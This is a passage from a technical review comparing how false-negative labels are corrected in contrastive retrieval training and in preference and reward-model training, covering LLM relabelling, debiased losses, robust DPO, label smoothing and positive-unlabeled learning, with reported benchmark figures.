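Relabelling gave the best average in every column. It improved on the original labels by 0.7 and 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.8 and 1.7 points on AIR-Bench (one point is 0.01). Removing the false negatives helped E5 a little and Qwen not at all, so Qwen's whole gain came from having more positives. Removing whole examples discarded more than half of the training data but lowered E5's scores by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, which suggests that the discarded examples were of little use with their original labels.

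The improvement was largest on the seven BEIR datasets whose subjects were not in the training data, where E5's average rose from 0.425 to 0.445. The cleaned data also helped a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and passage together and re-sorts the initial search results. Its BEIR average rose from 0.575 to 0.583.

Thakur and colleagues also tested how well existing rerankers' scores alone could identify the same false negatives. If a query had three false negatives, for example, they counted how many were among the reranker's top three candidates. The best reranker found 88% in the dataset of scientific papers and 78% in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but only 64% in HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 53% in a dataset of financial questions. If GPT-4o's judgements are right, no cutoff on these scores would cleanly separate false negatives from true negatives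 in the last two datasets.

However, GPT-4o's judgements are far from certain. Three people judged 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives without seeing the models' answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.390 between the people and GPT-4o, and 0.320 between the people and GPT-4o-mini. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the people and GPT-4o had each called half of the passages relevant, a kappa of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 70% of them.

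Some of the disagreements are probably GPT-4o's mistakes. One query asks which of two magazines, *Latin Mass* or *Saveur*, is about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. In other cases the original label was wrong. For a question about when the leading ice hockey league began, one of the passages labeled positive gives 1997, the year a single team was established, while a passage labeled negative correctly gives 1917. The gains in the table show that the new positives helped on balance, though a fair number of them are likely wrong.

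### Three outcomes instead of two

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the commercial models with an open one, Qwen3-32B, and allows for doubtful cases. For each passage, the model first copies a sentence or two that answers the query, or reports that the passage has no answer. It then ranks the copied answers. A negative whose answer ranks above that of the marked passage becomes a positive. The method drops negatives whose answers rank lower and keeps only passages with no answer as negatives.

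For the query "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the marked passage gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 mm Hg, and two of the negatives give 10 to 21. The method dropped both negatives. They are clearly relevant, but it is less clear that they are better answers than the marked passage, and dropping them avoids having to decide.

Choi and colleagues tested each step with LG-ANNA, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model. Its BEIR average was 0.546 with the original labels, 0.547 with only doubtful passages dropped, 0.551 with only relabelling and 0.554 with both. As Thakur and colleagues also found, most of the benefit came from relabelling, and dropping added a little more.

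With E5, the full method reached 0.521, compared with 0.515 for the GPT-4o cascade and 0.511 for the 95% limit from NV-Retriever. These comparisons need some caution. The E5 scores for the original labels and the cascade are identical on all 16 datasets to those that Thakur and colleagues published, so they were probably copied from that paper and come from another team's training runs. The scores for relabelling alone also exactly match earlier scores for a different treatment, removing the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini flagged. That column is probably a mistake, so the results for LG-ANNA are a better guide to what each step contributes.

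The benefit of relabelling depends heavily on the quality of the labelling model. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, E5's average fell from 0.508 with the original labels to 0.501. This drop would have been hard to predict from agreement with human judgements on 500 pairs, where kappa was 0.312 for the small model and 0.373 for the large one. GPT-4o-mini had a similar kappa of 0.320 on different pairs in the earlier study, yet relabelling with it alone raised E5's average to 0.514.

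The number of changes may explain the difference better. Out of ten hard negatives per query, Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 and dropped 3.9, which left three. Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2, which left about six. Qwen3-8B therefore removed most of the hard negatives that the retrieval model was supposed to learn from, and also added doubtful positives.

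## How the two sets of methods compare

Contrastive learning and reward modelling use the same loss function, so a correction for false negatives in one field might also work in the other. This depends on where the negatives come from and how many there are.

### InfoNCE with one negative

With a single negative, InfoNCE gives the positive a probability of e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)). Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s⁺) gives

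1 / (1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻))) = σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

The loss is therefore −log σ(m), the Bradley–Terry loss, with the difference in similarity as the margin. An anchor with similarities of 3 to its positive and 1 to its negative produces the same derivative as a preference pair with those scores. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) derives DPO from this formula by replacing the similarity with the implicit reward. Recommender systems have used the same loss for years under the name Bayesian personalized ranking, as *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2024) points out.

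Unlike rewards, similarities are bounded. At a temperature of 0.5, a similarity lies between −2 and 2, so the margin between two similarities can't exceed 4.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive the DPO loss another way. They fit a model to responses drawn from an ideal language model. A response's probability is its own weight divided by the total weight of all possible responses. That total has too many terms to compute, so they estimate it from a sample. If the sample contains one response besides the preferred one, the result is the DPO loss, with that response as the rejected one.

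In this derivation, a negative can be a good response, because the total includes good responses too. Training pushes them down as negatives but also pulls them up as positives. This balance fails if some good responses never appear as positives. In one dataset, Chen and colleagues removed the second-ranked of seven responses to reduce noise. They always used the top-ranked response as the chosen one, so training could only have pushed the second-ranked one down.

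### Matching the methods

| Contrastive learning | Preference pairs | What both do | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased loss | Robust DPO | Subtract the expected share of wrong examples | The debiased loss assumes errors only among the negatives |
| Elimination | Margin filtering | Leave out suspected errors | Filtering also removes the chosen response |
| Attraction | Label flipping | Turn a suspected false negative into a positive | Flipping also turns the chosen response into a negative |
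| Relabelling passages | Re-annotation | Replace a label with a new judgement | A passage is relevant or not, while a pair label only gives an order |
| Uniform share in the target | Label smoothing | Make every label less certain | The effect depends on the number of candidates |

The debiased loss and robust DPO both treat the data as a mixture of right and wrong examples, subtract the wrong part and rescale the rest. The debiased loss divides by 1 − τ⁺, and robust DPO divides by 1 − 2ε. The flip rate ε is doubled because a flipped label misplaces both responses in the pair, whereas the positives in contrastive learning are reliable.

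Robust DPO subtracts one loss from another, so its average over random flips is exact for every pair. The debiased loss subtracts inside the logarithm and needs many negatives to estimate an average. Applied to a single pair, it becomes, apart from a constant,

−log σ(m + log(1 − 2τ⁺)).

If τ⁺ is 0.2, the added term is −0.51, which has the same effect on the loss as reducing every margin by about half a point. At a margin of zero, the derivative is −0.63 instead of −0.50, so training separates two equally good responses faster than it would with the plain loss. This continues until the margin reaches log(1/τ⁺), or 1.61, where the estimate for the true negatives falls to zero. The floor that Chuang and colleagues added then applies, and training stops lowering the rejected response's reward. Rewards have no minimum from which to calculate this floor, so a developer would have to choose a value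 close to zero. On single pairs, the debiased loss would therefore mainly limit the margin, much as label smoothing does, but it would increase the margin faster until it reached that limit.

Margin filtering discards the whole comparison, so it is closer to the retrieval method of removing whole training examples, which Thakur and colleagues also tested.

Attraction has no exact counterpart for a tied pair. It keeps the original positive and adds the false negative as a second one, so both can be good. Flipping the label of a tie makes the chosen response the negative, so the reward model still learns to score one of two equally good responses above the other. A soft label of one half brings their scores together, but it would do the same for two equally bad responses.

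### Moving the uncertainty into the target

In *I-Con*, Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025) connect debiasing with label smoothing. They show that more than 23 methods, including InfoNCE and ordinary classification, minimise the difference between a target probability distribution over an item's possible matches and the model's own distribution. In InfoNCE, the target gives the positive a probability of 1, and the model's distribution is a softmax over similarities.

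Chuang and colleagues leave the target alone and change the softmax. Alshammari and colleagues object that the result is no longer a true probability distribution, which makes it hard to use for clustering or supervised learning. They change the target instead, to

(1 − α)p + α/N,

where p is the original target, N the number of candidates and α the share of probability that they spread evenly. They compare this to label smoothing, and for a preference pair it is exactly that. With N = 2, the chosen response has a target of 1 − α/2 and the rejected one α/2, which is label smoothing with ε = α/2.

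When an individual pair has a margin of zero, label smoothing weakens the gradient that separates its two scores, while the debiased loss, like robust DPO, strengthens it.

The α values of 0.6 to 0.8 that Alshammari and colleagues recommend for images can't simply be reused for preference pairs. With 1,000 candidates and α = 0.6, the positive has a target of about 0.40 and every other candidate has 0.0006, so training stops widening the gap once the positive scores 6.5 points above the rest. In a preference pair, the same α gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3, and a gap of only 0.85 points.

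Alshammari and colleagues tested the idea on grouping ImageNet photographs without labels, not on preference data. Changing the target raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across three network sizes. Most of the paper's headline 8% gain over earlier work comes from the rest of the clustering method, which was within 2.3 points of the final results without this change.

### Judged and unjudged negatives

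A rejected response in preference data has lost a comparison with another response, while random negatives in contrastive learning are used without anyone checking them. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) calls the definition of negatives the main difference between InfoNCE and its own version of DPO. It uses the model's response to an altered image as the rejected response, whereas contrastive learning would treat the altered image as a positive.

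An experiment on people's choices of cards suggests that the source of the negatives matters. In *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (2024), a model trained with the standard InfoNCE loss, which uses the other examples in a batch as negatives, predicted 54.2% of choices correctly. Those negatives are cards picked in other situations, so they provide little information about what someone turned down in this one. A version of the loss adapted to the context of each choice reached 68.8%, and a loss that compares one positive with one negative reached 67.2%.

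Debiasing works better when the negatives are unjudged, even in preference data. Recommender data, for example, usually record what a user clicked but not whether they would have liked the other items. *Revisiting Recommendation Loss Functions through Contrastive Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) found that the debiased version of InfoNCE beat the plain one on all three of its datasets, which covered local businesses, places people had visited, and books.

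In contrastive learning, a developer can estimate the share of false negatives from how common each class is. If 30% of the photographs show dogs, about 30% of the random negatives for a dog photograph are false. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) therefore gives each sample its own rate, whereas Chuang and colleagues use one constant. With preference data, a developer can't estimate the flip rate from the labels alone. Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods for noisy labels on HH-RLHF and judged them a poor fit for preferences, because most assume that errors don't depend on the example.

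### How many negatives share an error

A contrastive update divides its push among many negatives. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which applies an InfoNCE-style loss to checked answers, proves that the total push on the negatives equals the total pull on the positives. Suppose e^s, where s is an answer's score, is 4 for the positive and for one false negative, and 1.22 for each of 255 true negatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the false negative's score is 4/319, or about 0.013. If the false negative were the only negative, as in a preference pair, the derivative would be 0.5.

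False negatives aren't necessarily worse for pairs on average, but subtracting an average share corrects them less well. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the negatives are false, the false ones receive 27% of the push with 256 negatives per anchor and would receive only 19% with one. With 256 negatives, every anchor has a similar number of false ones, so subtracting an average share is roughly right every time. With one negative per pair, nine pairs in ten need no correction and the other has entirely the wrong label, so subtracting a tenth from every pair corrects the nine too much and the mislabeled one too little.

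Using many negatives can cause a different problem. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend items, starting from a method that averages the implicit rewards of all the negatives. Beyond a certain number of negatives, recommendations got worse although the training loss kept falling. During training, the share of negatives that scored at least as high as the positive rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Hu and colleagues concluded that easy negatives were outweighing the few that the model still confused with the positive.

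To fix this, they train only on negatives that score above the positive or, if there are none, on the highest-scoring group. These are also the items most likely to be false negatives, since a user may have skipped a game they would have enjoyed. The rule uses only the model's probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish false negatives from items the model scored too high by mistake.

### Near-copies and hard negatives

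Similarity to the positive means different things in the two fields. In retrieval, a passage that closely resembles the positive is probably another good answer, so RzenEmbed drops it. In preference data, a rejected solution that differs from the chosen one by a single wrong sign may be the most useful negative, and DCRM favours such pairs.

DPO can also fail when the rejected response is nearly identical to the chosen one. Chen and colleagues made rejected responses by swapping two tokens in the chosen ones. A Llama 3.1 model trained on these pairs won 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34% when trained with ordinary rejected responses. DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, so both probabilities can fall. A separate reward model may not have this problem because it doesn't assign probabilities to text, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

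MC-PO picks hard negatives much as Robinson and colleagues do for images. It draws the rejected response from several candidates with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's current implicit reward. Candidates with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would be chosen with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The table shows win rates for the same model with and without a swapped-token copy among the candidates.

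| Choice of rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, with copy | Arena-Hard, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (DPO) | 33.7% | 60.3% | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| By current reward (MC-PO) | 35.8% | 63.8% | 29.0% | 58.1% |

Chen and colleagues call MC-PO robust to such copies, although its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still fell by seven points. It is also unclear why MC-PO does better than random choice here. A near-copy should have almost the same implicit reward as the chosen response, so MC-PO should pick it often.

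Always picking the candidate with the lowest reward gave worse and less stable results, and so did removing the better candidates from the data. Hard negatives therefore seem to help DPO, as they help contrastive learning. But all these datasets lacked the second-ranked response, the one most likely to be a false negative, so the experiments don't show how much harm including it would have done.

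### Groups with several good responses

With three or more responses, a loss can treat two as good and one as bad. One way to do this, used in InfoNCA, is to give each response a target probability, such as 0.5 for each good response and 0 for the bad one. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the derivative of its loss with respect to each response's score is the model's probability minus the target. With only two responses, the targets are equivalent to an ordinary soft label.

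In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) train language models on mathematics by sampling eight answers to each problem and treating every answer with the highest reward as a positive. The loss compares each positive with all the negatives but leaves the other positives out of the denominator, so one correct answer never serves as a negative for another.

The table compares the two losses for an invented group. A positive derivative means that training lowers the score.

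| Response | Score | Targets of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | Other positives left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | +0.34 | −0.02 |
| Good | 1 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Bad | 0 | +0.04 | +0.16 |

The target probabilities move the two good responses closer together, partly by lowering the one that scores higher. ReNCE raises both and has no term that makes them equal.

Leaving the other positives out of the denominator gave an average of 62.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.6% when they were kept in and 60.2% for pairwise losses. Repeated evaluations varied a lot, so a two-point gap is only suggestive. The result may also not apply to reward models. Making a correct answer less likely doesn't help a language model, but a reward model should give equally good answers equal scores, and keeping the other positives in the denominator encourages this.

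ReNCE's results also depend on which problems it uses. Zhang and Stratos keep only those where at most half of the answers earn the top reward. When they allowed nearly all problems with mixed results, the average fell from 63.0% to 58.9%. They suspect that easy problems add noise. Checker errors could contribute to that noise, since a rejected answer to an easy problem is more likely to be correct. ReNCE can also create false positives. If no answer is correct, the highest reward is 0.1, given for putting a wrong answer in the required box, and the answers that earn it become the positives.

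### Contrastive losses in reward models

In 2024, Wang and colleagues added a contrastive loss, multiplied by a constant, to the usual pairwise loss for reward models, because the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. One version, SimCSE, passes the same text through the network twice while dropout switches off different parts each time. The two embeddings form a positive pair, and the other texts in the batch are the negatives. Another version, SwAV, checks whether two such embeddings fall into the same cluster.

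The reward models made reinforcement learning steadier, and GPT-4 rated the resulting language models slightly higher, with SimCSE doing best overall. However, the contrastive term does not address wrong labels, because it is computed from the texts in the batch, which are the same whichever response the annotator chose. The term also creates false negatives by pushing apart the embeddings of two equally good answers.

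A literature search in October 2026 found no study that trains a reward model with the debiased contrastive loss. The closest work uses positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on examples known to be positive and others that may be either positive or negative. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses it to adapt language models to individual users. Its estimate of the loss on true negatives is

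(loss on unlabelled examples − π × loss on positives) / (1 − π),

where both losses treat the examples as negatives and π is the share of positives. This is the debiasing formula with losses in place of e^s. Because it subtracts losses, as robust DPO does, it doesn't need many negatives for each positive.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies positive–unlabelled learning to AI judges. It treats verdicts that a person has confirmed as positives and verdicts that no person has checked as unlabelled. According to the paper, reversing a confirmed pair does not produce an example of the negative class. Robust DPO, by contrast, assumes that every error is a reversal.

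*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) builds the correction into DPO. It creates pairs by editing a report so that one version mentions a finding and the other omits it. The original report determines which version is preferred, but radiologists don't mention everything, so most labeling errors are findings wrongly treated as absent. The method subtracts the expected contribution of these errors from the loss. On average, this recovers the gradient that correct labels would give, if the developer knows the true rate and radiologists omit findings at random. The second condition would fail if they omitted mild cases more often than severe ones.
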